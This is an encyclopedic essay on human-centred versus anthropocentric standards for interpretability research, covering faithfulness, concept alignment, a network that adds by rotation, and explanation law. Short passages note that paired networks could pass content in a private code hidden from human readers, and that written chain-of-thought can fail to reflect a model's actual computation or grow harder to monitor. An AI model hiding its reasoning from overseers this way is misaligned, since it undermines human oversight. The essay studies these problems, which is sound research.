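# Human-centred and anthropocentric standards for interpretability in AI research

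## What it means for an interpretability standard to be human-centred or anthropocentric

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, and also the degree to which anyone can explain a given model in that way. Researchers need standards for accepting, rejecting and ranking these explanations. Some standards require an explanation to use concepts people already have, to convince its readers, or to help somebody do a job. Others refer only to the model and require the explanation to match its computation. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much standards should depend on people, and writers on the subject often use "human-centred" and "anthropocentric" interchangeably. The difference between them matters because a standard can serve people well without taking human ways of thinking as its measure.

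### Networks, features and concepts

The models in question are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, passes them through a series of layers that multiply, add and transform them, and reads an output off the last layer. The multipliers, called weights, start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the procedure the network ends up using. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

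As a network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with access to the model can read and change all of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but the numbers are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a model by its internal causal processes, not only by its inputs and outputs. Its practitioners alter activations or weights and observe how the output changes, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without helping to produce it.

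Interpretability researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that a model represents internally and uses in its computation. An image classifier, for example, might represent the presence of an edge. A concept is broader. It is a reusable unit of knowledge, such as "dog", that helps a person or a model to classify, predict or act. Barez and colleagues add that a concept "need not admit a natural human description", so their definition does not require concepts to be intelligible to people, though some are.

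Features rarely correspond to single neurons. One neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated to a person, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. Another language model usually then writes a label for what each feature stands for. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels did not fit how the features behaved. Some of these may be badly labelled versions of familiar concepts, and some may be concepts that people lack, but a bad label alone is not enough to distinguish between these cases.

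### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that much research conflated the two, and that this was dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge trusts a false account when making a decision with legal consequences.

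An explanation can be useful to people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they trust the model when the highlights look sensible and doubt it when they don't. But the highlights are entirely unfaithful, since none of them reflect what the model relied on. The tool would still score well in a study that measured only users' performance.

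From this they conclude that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

A test that leaves people out can still be unsound. In one recent technique, one network describes a model's internal state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from those words. Success is supposed to show that the words carried the content. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two networks could develop a private code, so that the reconstruction succeeds but a human reader learns nothing. The paper also argues that a check must be able to fail. Some older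 explanation methods produced the same output even after researchers had replaced the model's weights with random ones, which showed that those methods were not describing the model.

### Where people can enter a standard

An interpretability standard can involve people through its audience, vocabulary, judge or purpose. These usually occur together, and the private code is a useful case because it separates them.

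The audience is whoever the explanation is for, and a patient, a regulator and an engineer need different things. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines interpretability relative to an "entity" that has a formal language (a fixed set of symbols, each with a definite meaning) and whose goal is to simulate the model, verify its decisions or find a fault. This entity could be a person or a program.

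Vocabulary is a separate choice. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". Each condition can be well defined, even familiar, and still nobody could make sense of the whole rule. So an explanation can be in human terms and be useless to a human audience. Conversely, specialists work every day with quantities that have no name in ordinary language.

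The judge is the person or test that determines whether an explanation is good. Readers can rate the explanation, or researchers can measure whether it helps readers. Researchers can also test it on the model by deleting the component it describes as responsible for a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour goes away. The purpose is what the explanation is meant to achieve, such as catching a faulty medical model before it harms someone, contesting a loan decision, or satisfying curiosity.

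A standard is human-centred if it requires explanations to serve people's needs and purposes. The term mainly describes what explanations are for, though it often also describes who they are for. A standard is anthropocentric if it takes human perception, concepts or methods as the measure of what a model represents or does, usually through the vocabulary it expects explanations to use and its choice of judge. Using human judges does not always make a standard anthropocentric. For example, asking nurses is the obvious way to find out whether an explanation helps them, but the standard becomes anthropocentric if it treats their verdict as a fact about the model.

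Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model that reads chest X-rays will make errors on images from a new scanner. Its engineers find a pattern of activations that none of them can name. The errors stop when they suppress the pattern and return when they strengthen it, so they install an alarm that goes off whenever the pattern appears. This standard is human-centred because its purpose is to protect patients and the staff who treat them. It is not anthropocentric, because the engineers describe the pattern as a list of numbers and test it by experiment. Suppose instead that the hospital accepts only explanations in which every feature has a plain English label, and the labels are as unreliable as those in the coffee-and-coffins work. That requirement is anthropocentric but not human-centred, because it helps no one.

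The literature does not distinguish the two terms this way, or in any one way. When Barez and colleagues call mechanistic methods "largely human-centric", they mean that these methods aim at understanding that people can interpret and reason about, so the term concerns the audience. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining explanations, uses the word for evaluation that considers how people process an explanation as well as whether it is faithful. In an online forum post titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a newcomer complains that researchers define features in a "weird human centric way", as if networks had to divide up images and text as people do. That complaint is about vocabulary, so "anthropocentric" would be the better word. The division between the two terms is therefore a convention, adopted so that an objection to human vocabulary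 does not count as an objection to serving people, or vice versa.

### Anthropocentric bias and its neighbours

The most careful account of anthropocentrism about AI models comes from research on which mental capacities language models have, a question related to interpretability. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), Millière and Rathkopf describe the bias as holding models to human standards without adequately justifying their use. They identify two forms of it that other researchers had neglected.

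Both depend on a distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system does on a test, while competence is its ability to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. A student may score well by cheating, or prepare well and still score badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily warn that a language model's good score may not reflect competence, but almost never consider that a competent model may score badly.

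The first bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure. In their example, an experimenter can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or just check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that comparing probabilities gave different and often better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even if it tracks grammar well. An interpretability researcher could easily make the same mistake by asking a model to describe its method in words and concluding from a poor description that it had none.

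The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, applies when a model succeeds. A mechanistic chauvinist accepts that the model gets the right answers but treats any substantial difference from the human way of getting them as a sign that the model's solution lacks generality. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A model that has memorised a giant table of sums is not competent at adding, because it cannot do sums that are not in the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure is competent even if no person adds that way. For them, competence depends on generality and flexibility, not on resemblance to human thought.

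They argue that researchers may use human abilities as a template for their search, provided that they do not require models to match it and that they treat whether a model has a given ability as a question that evidence can answer. This is their reply to the objection that human thought seems to be the only standard available, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text that people wrote. The reply seems right, and it also applies to interpretability, where it is sensible to look first for concepts with human names but not to look only for those.

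Ye (2025) draws much the same distinction in *Anthropocentrism*, an essay about consciousness. She calls it benign to use the human case provisionally and pernicious to use it as a requirement. One of her examples is the mirror test for self-awareness, which psychologists adapted from work with children. Many intelligent animals fail it, but dogs, which rely on smell, can tell their own scent from a modified version of it. The visual test was a reasonable first attempt, but it was a mistake to treat failing it as proof that an animal had no self-awareness of any kind.

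Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a system without sufficient evidence, whereas anthropocentrism means being too slow to recognise an ability that does not look like a person's. Correcting for one can make the other worse. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this has happened in machine learning, where a reasonable wish to counter hype has led to anthropocentric bias. Interpretability research is open to both errors. As they note, researchers can extract a feature from a large network even when that feature contributes little to what the network does. If the feature also has an appealing human name, it is very tempting to project human traits onto the network.

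A third error, anthropofabulation, is to define mental abilities by the human case and then exaggerate how well people perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term in work on animal minds. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he applies it to neural networks, and complains that critics examine the machine's performance closely but hardly look at the human performance they compare it with. For example, it would be anthropofabulation to deny that a model can reason because it made a mistake that most adults also make. A mechanistic chauvinist, by contrast, can be accurate about human performance and still go wrong by insisting that a model use the human process.

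Environmental philosophers have long debated anthropocentrism. *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* (Mylius, 2018) distinguishes perceptual, descriptive and normative kinds. A way of thinking is perceptually anthropocentric if it draws on information from human senses. All human thinking does this, even when aided by instruments such as microscopes, so this kind is unavoidable and not a reason for criticism. A way of thinking is descriptively anthropocentric if it starts from human beings or describes other things by reference to them. It is actively normative if it includes claims of human superiority or prescriptions based on them, and passively normative if it merely steers inquiry in a way that privileges humans.

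Mylius uses an analogy with astronomy to separate description from value. A heliocentric model puts the sun at the centre of the solar system, but no one takes this to mean that the sun is the most valuable thing in it. His typology applies fairly well to interpretability. Every standard with a human audience is perceptually anthropocentric, because a person eventually reads the explanation. The disputed standards are descriptively anthropocentric, and more strongly than Mylius's definition requires, since they use human concepts as the measure and not just as a starting point. They closely fit one variety he describes, which takes a concept developed in the study of people and applies it to the world at large.

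The passive normative kind is a problem even when nobody believes that human concepts are superior, because researchers who look only for features they can name will mostly find those. Barez and colleagues report that most interpretability research concentrates on readily understood concepts, and that concepts which matter to a model's computation but fit no human category remain underexplored. Their scarcity in the literature is therefore not evidence that they are rare in models.

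### A network that adds by rotation

A method can be unhuman and still intelligible, contrary to what mechanistic chauvinism might suggest. In a well-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. Modular addition is like arithmetic on a clock face, where the count returns to zero at the modulus, here 113. They then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network did the addition.

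The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. A person who adds 5 and 4 on a seven-hour clock gets 9, subtracts 7 and answers 2. The network instead treats each number *n* as a rotation through the angle 2π*n*/7 and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines two rotations by a rule from school trigonometry. Writing *w* for 2π/7,

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

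and a matching rule gives the sine. From these it computes a score for every possible answer *c*, namely cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the rotation for *c* exactly undoes the combined rotation for *a* and *b*. For 5 + 4 the score is cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7):

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

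The highest score is at 2, and that is the output. There is no step at which the network subtracts 7.

With the real modulus of 113, a single cosine would separate the answers badly, since the next-best answer would score about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network instead added together cosines of five frequencies, which amounts to winding the numbers round the circle at five different speeds. All five cosines peak at the right answer, and elsewhere they tend to cancel.

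Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation rather than relying on how neat it looks. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the original scores and had a lower loss. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) later found the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which has a different design, and confirmed it by intervening on the weights.

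People don't add this way, but a reader who knows some trigonometry can follow every step. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related mathematical tasks, calls the algorithm completely understandable. An algorithm can therefore be human-understandable without being human-like, and a standard that requires the second to ensure the first is too strict. In terms of the four places, the audience and vocabulary were human, but the explanation was judged by experiments on the network, and the network's method did not have to resemble a person's.

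The same network is also a small example of auxiliary oversight. Early in training it memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. The general method formed gradually, well before accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped. That jump came only as training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a poor test score during that period would have hidden a general solution that was already present.

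It is doubtful how far this example generalises. The network was tiny, and *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. Researchers also favour such tasks because they already know what a good solution should look like, which is the reason *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* gives for its own choice. Most importantly, the network's method was unfamiliar but used sines and cosines, which were human concepts long before any network used them. A model that relied on concepts nobody had would be a harder test.

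There are four competing views on what to require of explanations. The first is that interpretability means understanding by people, as Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define it, so an explanation nobody can follow has failed. The second is that an explanation must first be faithful to the model, and that a reader's approval is no evidence that it is. The third is that people should learn new concepts from the machine where necessary, rather than force everything it does into concepts they already have. The fourth is that people don't need to understand results that tests or formal proofs have shown to be reliable.

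## The view that interpretability means understanding by people

People who hold that interpretability means understanding by people argue that the reader belongs in the definition. A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of what the network computes, and anyone with a large enough computer could use it to reproduce every output. A standard that referred only to the model would have to give the list the highest score, but nobody would call the list an explanation, because no reader could learn anything from it. On this view, a test without readers may measure something worthwhile, but it does not measure interpretability.

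Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They justified this definition by what people use explanations for. Engineers can measure a model's accuracy, but they often can't write down everything else they want from it. For example, nobody can list every situation where a self-driving car might fail, or every way a loan model might discriminate.

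Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and use that figure in calculations, but can't do the same for what a specification leaves out. In one of their examples, a clinical system is designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice the omission.

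This is a better argument than the definition alone. If a requirement exists only in people's judgement, no program can check a model against it, so a person has to read the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that the argument has a limit. They think nobody needs an explanation where the stakes are low, or where long use has shown that a system works. Sorting letters by postal code is one of their examples.

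### Testing explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should test whether doctors diagnose it better with the explanation, and compare the improvement with the improvement from explanations written by people. This level provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

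Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do. Researchers might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output. Researchers might also show them the explanation, input and output, and ask how the input would have to change to get a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and try to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow this mainly for proxies that experiments with people have already validated. For example, someone must have shown that people understand sparser models better before a researcher can claim that a sparser model is more interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim make exceptions for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would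 be unethical.

The problem of plausibility affects some human tests more than others. Asking people which of two explanations is better measures little besides plausibility. Asking them to predict the model's output scores them against what the model really does, but Jacovi and Goldberg's deceptive highlighting tool could still pass this test. On a yes-or-no task, a reader who knew the right answer could work out the model's output from whether the highlights looked sensible. The tool would fail if readers had to say which words to change to alter the output, since changing the highlighted words would not reliably alter it. An experiment on people can therefore also test the model, depending on what people are asked to do.

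### De Regt on intelligible theories

Philosophers of science have asked, outside AI research, whether understanding depends on the person who understands. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that it does. Scientists need an explanation to understand a phenomenon, and they usually get one by building a model of the phenomenon from a theory. They have no rules for deciding which details to keep, so building the model takes skill, and the theory must suit the skills they have. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt summarises his view by calling theories intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully.

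He also offers a test, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The standard example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. When a gas is heated in a sealed container, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Anyone who grasps the theory can therefore see that the pressure will rise before calculating by how much.

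In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) contrast such a theory with an oracle whose predictions always come true. Scientists would find the oracle useful but would not think it had given them understanding, because they could not see how the predictions came about. A very accurate neural network is rather like the oracle. An engineer can run it on any input but may be unable to predict which way the output will move if the input changes slightly.

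In *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?*, de Regt argues that understanding is a skill rather than a kind of knowledge, and that its crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, not that it be true. That may be reasonable for physics, where scientists still learn a great deal from idealised or superseded theories, and de Regt does require explanations to fit the evidence. It's riskier for interpretability, where an engineer who wants to know why a particular model failed needs the real cause. User studies have found that some explanations satisfy people but mislead them.

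*Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) lists intelligibility, sufficient truth and sufficient accuracy of representation as separate necessary conditions for ideal understanding. This version suits interpretability better because it keeps the claim that an account nobody can follow provides no understanding, without suggesting that an account people can follow must be correct.

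### When the same word means different things

An engineer cannot tell from De Regt's test what to measure in a network. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, tried to describe the person's role in interpretability mathematically. They treat interpretability as a model's ability to communicate with a specific person, and require each concept's name to have the same, or nearly the same, meaning in the model as it has for that person. They mainly apply this to models that first compute a few labelled quantities, such as "redness", and then base their predictions on them.

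They ask us to imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person has, and a screen showing the model's quantities. Turning the "redness" knob makes the apple in the picture redder. If the person can see which quantity responds, and can anticipate how, the name "redness" can safely go to that quantity. For concepts that can vary independently of one another, this gives the formula

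*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*H*, *N*ⱼ),

where *M*ⱼ is one of the model's quantities, *H* is the single human concept matched with it and *N*ⱼ is random noise. There are two conditions. Changing any other concept while *H* stays fixed must leave *M*ⱼ alone. And as *H* increases, *M*ⱼ must on average always rise or always fall.

A small example shows how each condition can fail. Suppose a person rates apples for redness *r* and size *s*, both from 0 to 1, and a model has a quantity labelled "redness". Here are three formulas it might be using:

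| Apple | *r* | *s* | Aligned: 2*r* + 1 | Mixed: (*r* + *s*)/2 | Folded: \|2*r* − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Large, green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Small, red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Large, red | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Medium, half red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The aligned quantity uses a different scale from the person's, but this doesn't matter because a redder apple always scores higher. The mixed quantity breaks the first condition. It gives 0.5 to both a large green apple and a small red one, so a grower who learns that the model rejected an apple for its "redness" of 0.5 learns almost nothing about its colour. The folded quantity depends only on redness but breaks the second condition, since bright red and bright green apples both score 0.8. Researchers often aim for disentanglement, where each quantity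 in a representation tracks only one factor. The folded quantity has this property, but its name would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

Checking the model's quantities against human labels may not reveal the problem. If every apple in the test set were either small and green or large and red, the mixed quantity would match the person's ratings exactly, at 0.1 and 0.9. The fault would appear only when the model was given a large green apple.

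Something similar, called concept leakage, happens in real networks. In an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network learned the shape and size of simple white figures from fully labelled images, with every figure in the centre. Researchers then moved the figures towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. A second model used the quantities labelled "shape" and "size" to predict which corner a figure was nearer to, and did better than chance because both quantities contained information about position. Marconato and colleagues prove that a representation which meets their conditions cannot leak in this way.

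They do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since a reader can still misread an explanation because of inattention or too much information. Nor does alignment have to be perfect or cover everything. A model that sorts apples by ripeness needs a shared meaning for "red" but perhaps not for "blue". They also separate alignment from faithfulness. If a tool extracts concepts from an ordinary network, alignment is how well those concepts match the person's, and faithfulness is how well they match the network. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their theory is therefore less anthropocentric than its title suggests, because it uses human concepts to measure whether communication succeeds and leaves open what the network itself represents.

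### A reader with limited capacity

*The Standard Interpretable Model* extends the idea from single concepts to whole models. It defines interpretability relative to a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three requirements. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, at least to the extent that a change that makes an apple rounder for the user also raises the model's score for "round". Second, the prediction must depend only on the shared concepts, so changing the background of a picture makes no difference to a model that identifies apples by size and roundness. Third, the model must combine the concepts in ways the user can handle.

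The paper makes the last requirement precise by specifying which operations should leave a function unchanged. Suppose the user can only reason about straight-line relationships. The operation then replaces the function's value at any concept value *c* with the average of its values at *c* − *δ* and *c* + *δ*. This leaves a straight line unchanged but turns *c*² into *c*² + *δ*², so *c*² is not allowed in the user's models.

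Once somebody has fixed the vocabulary and the limits, whether a model meets the requirements can be settled mathematically, without a user study. People are still needed to set the requirements and decide how to present the results. This is a good answer to the complaint that a standard that refers to a reader must be subjective. It also makes the standard less dependent on people, since the user may be a program.

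The paper's experiments suggest that current models often fall short. The researchers coloured images of handwritten digits in increasingly strong red and asked vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, which of two images was redder. Two of the models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. For one of these, Moondream2, the researchers recovered the correct order by comparing the model's internal representations of the images with those of reference images. The model had the information but failed to express it, which is the kind of case Millière and Rathkopf's "auxiliary oversight" describes.

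Another experiment looked at chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. The researchers measured whether the directions of change that affect a prediction also affect the written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (greatest violation), Qwen2.5 consistently scored above 0.8. The measure covers only small changes, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant to the answers. It does show why readable text is not enough to meet the requirement that predictions depend on shared concepts.

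The requirements also make models worse at predicting text. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories, using 623 concepts. A model that had to predict each word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (higher perplexity means worse prediction). Adding a "residual", a second channel for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In the best version, the concept part trained on its own, so researchers could switch off the residual and leave a model that used only concepts.

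*The Standard Interpretable Model* concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. That seems too strong, because the version that a reader can explain entirely in shared concepts writes much worse than the fluent version, which relies on the residual. The design cleanly separates the shared concepts from the residual, which is useful, but the user still cannot describe much of what makes the model good.

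### Contesting decisions

The practical argument for requiring that people understand explanations is that people have to act on them. Someone refused a loan needs a reason they can dispute, such as a wrong income figure, rather than a pattern of activations. A bank that has to answer for its decisions must give reasons that a customer, an auditor or a court can assess. A doctor who can overrule a model needs some way of telling when to do so. An explanation that none of these people can follow has therefore failed, however well it describes the network.

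Oversight that depends on reading can also become harder as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8312), treats human understanding and accuracy as separate requirements for explanations. An explanation is "meaningful" if its intended audience can understand it. It meets the standard of "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process, whether or not the audience understands it. The report notes that the two requirements can conflict, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to understand, and simplifying it may leave it incomplete.

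The European Union's AI Act includes duties owed to particular groups of people. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are correct and comprehensible. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision about them on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

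Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but it does not mention the network's internal workings. A bank could perhaps comply by describing which facts about an applicant mattered and how its staff used the model's score, even if nobody knew how the network had calculated it. The article also sets no separate test of accuracy like NIST's, although a false explanation would hardly be meaningful. The Act therefore supports the claim that explanations must serve people, but leaves largely open what they must reveal about a model.

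The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For Article 13, the earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. Its chapter follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them appear to have moved with the other duties, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

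### Which people?

The phrase "understandable to a human" does not specify which human. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" (within a surface layer of cells), which most patients would not understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experience changes the units in which people think. For example, a clinician who knows that autism and ADHD are both developmental conditions can treat them as one item, while someone without that knowledge sees two. The time available also varies, since a nurse at a bedside may have seconds to read an explanation and a scientist may have hours.

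Experts differ from other readers in what they want from an explanation, as well as in how much they can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that some experts will prefer a larger model that confirms facts they already know over a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may care mostly about whether decisions are fair. Wanting one's knowledge confirmed is understandable, but it could lead experts to favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one. Model developers want to find and repair faults, and a quantity with no everyday name may be enough for that.

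Some of the people with the most at stake never see the model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the workers who supply and label data, developers, end users and "indirect stakeholders". They say that no formula can determine which indirect stakeholders should come first. If a doctor uses a language model to take notes, the doctor is the user, but an error may harm the patient. A study showing that doctors like an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it protects patients.

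Training also changes what people find intelligible. According to De Regt and Dieks, which theories meet their criterion for intelligibility depends on the context and can change over time. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it unintelligible that the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, but later physicists learned to treat this as ordinary. On a smaller scale, the network that adds by rotation is baffling to someone who has never studied trigonometry, but fairly clear to the same person after a year of studying it.

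If interpretability depends on people's understanding, a model could become interpretable without any change in its weights. An opponent could say that this makes the standard useless. Defenders can accept the consequence, since a book in Portuguese becomes readable to someone who learns Portuguese, and that doesn't make readability an illusion. They propose setting a standard for each audience that specifies who the reader is, what they know, how long they have and what they need to do, and then testing whether the explanation works for that audience. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compares this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates gives a different but equally consistent system.

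The reply works in principle, but it requires much more work. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table whose rows are real tasks and whose columns are explanation methods. Each cell records how well a method helped with a task. Researchers could use patterns in the table to predict what a new audience would need, instead of starting from scratch. They admit that filling the table would be expensive, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

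Fitting a model's vocabulary to one person can also require many labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues calculate that if a network's representation is not already aligned, matching it to a person's yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2 to the power of *ℓ* labelled examples, where *ℓ* is the number of concepts. With 20 concepts, that is over a million. With an aligned representation, the number grows only in proportion to *ℓ*. Labels from the public would be cheaper, but crowd workers lack the expertise for tasks such as diagnosis, and labels from general sources may not match what a particular doctor means by the same words.

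Separate standards for different audiences also leave the accuracy of explanations unchecked. A patient and a doctor can each receive an explanation that suits them, even if the two explanations contradict each other. Someone has to compare the explanations with the model to find out which is wrong, because asking both readers whether they understood will not show this.

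## The view that explanations answer to the model first

Interpretability researchers have already encountered explanations that contradict each other. *A Toy Model of Universality* explained how small networks perform a family of mathematical tasks. Stander and colleagues later gave a different explanation, and specialists could follow both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that both seemed valid explanations of the same model, although they described inconsistent mechanisms.

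People who put the model first start from the fact that a trained network performs a particular computation, fixed by its weights before anyone tries to explain it. An explanation is a claim about that computation. Like a mechanic's claim about why an engine stalls, it is right or wrong regardless of who hears it, and it is no more likely to be right because a listener finds it convincing.

Misunderstanding a model's computation has practical consequences. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them online. When an apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. An explanation that highlighted the label would look sensible, but it would not explain why CLIP relied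 on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the network, in neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knew about those neurons could predict how CLIP would treat other written labels. Kästner and Crook argue that safety in unfamiliar situations requires this kind of knowledge, because nobody can test every input.

### Equal answers from different steps

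An explanation can predict all of a model's outputs and still describe the wrong computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if, for inputs from a stated range, the values it gives for each layer also closely match the model's activations at that layer.

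Two methods of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* always give the same answer but take different steps. The first keeps a running total, and the second multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. When *n* is 4, the first produces 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the second produces 20 and then 10. Someone who believed that a machine used the second method when it used the first could not discover the mistake by comparing answers.

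Interfering with the machine would reveal the mistake. Adding 2 to the first number it produces changes the final answer to 12 if it keeps a running total, but to 11 if it multiplies and halves. If the device cannot store a number above 15, the running total works up to *n* = 5, but multiplying and halving fails at *n* = 4. An engineer who had tested the device only up to 3 would need to know the steps to predict where it would fail.

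Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation", from the German prefix for "original", for the explanation that researchers are trying to match. It is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures the model has learned. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent something, such as a dog. The pattern must carry information about whether a dog is present. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it while the network processes a picture of a cat makes the network more likely to treat the cat as a dog. Researchers can test all three conditions by experiment, without asking anyone whether the pattern looks like a sensible concept.

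Researchers cannot compare an explanation with the ur-explanation directly, however, so they need some other reason to think the two match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If a theory were badly wrong, it would be a miracle that it kept making accurate new predictions. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and what happens when researchers change them, it is probably close to the truth. Their example is the explanation of the modular-addition network. The argument depends on good tests of those predictions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

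Faithfulness alone does not rule out the complete list of weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that every network has a trivial explanation of this kind. They answer that a good explanation must compress. The list is too long to meet this requirement, so it can be rejected without asking a reader.

### Description length

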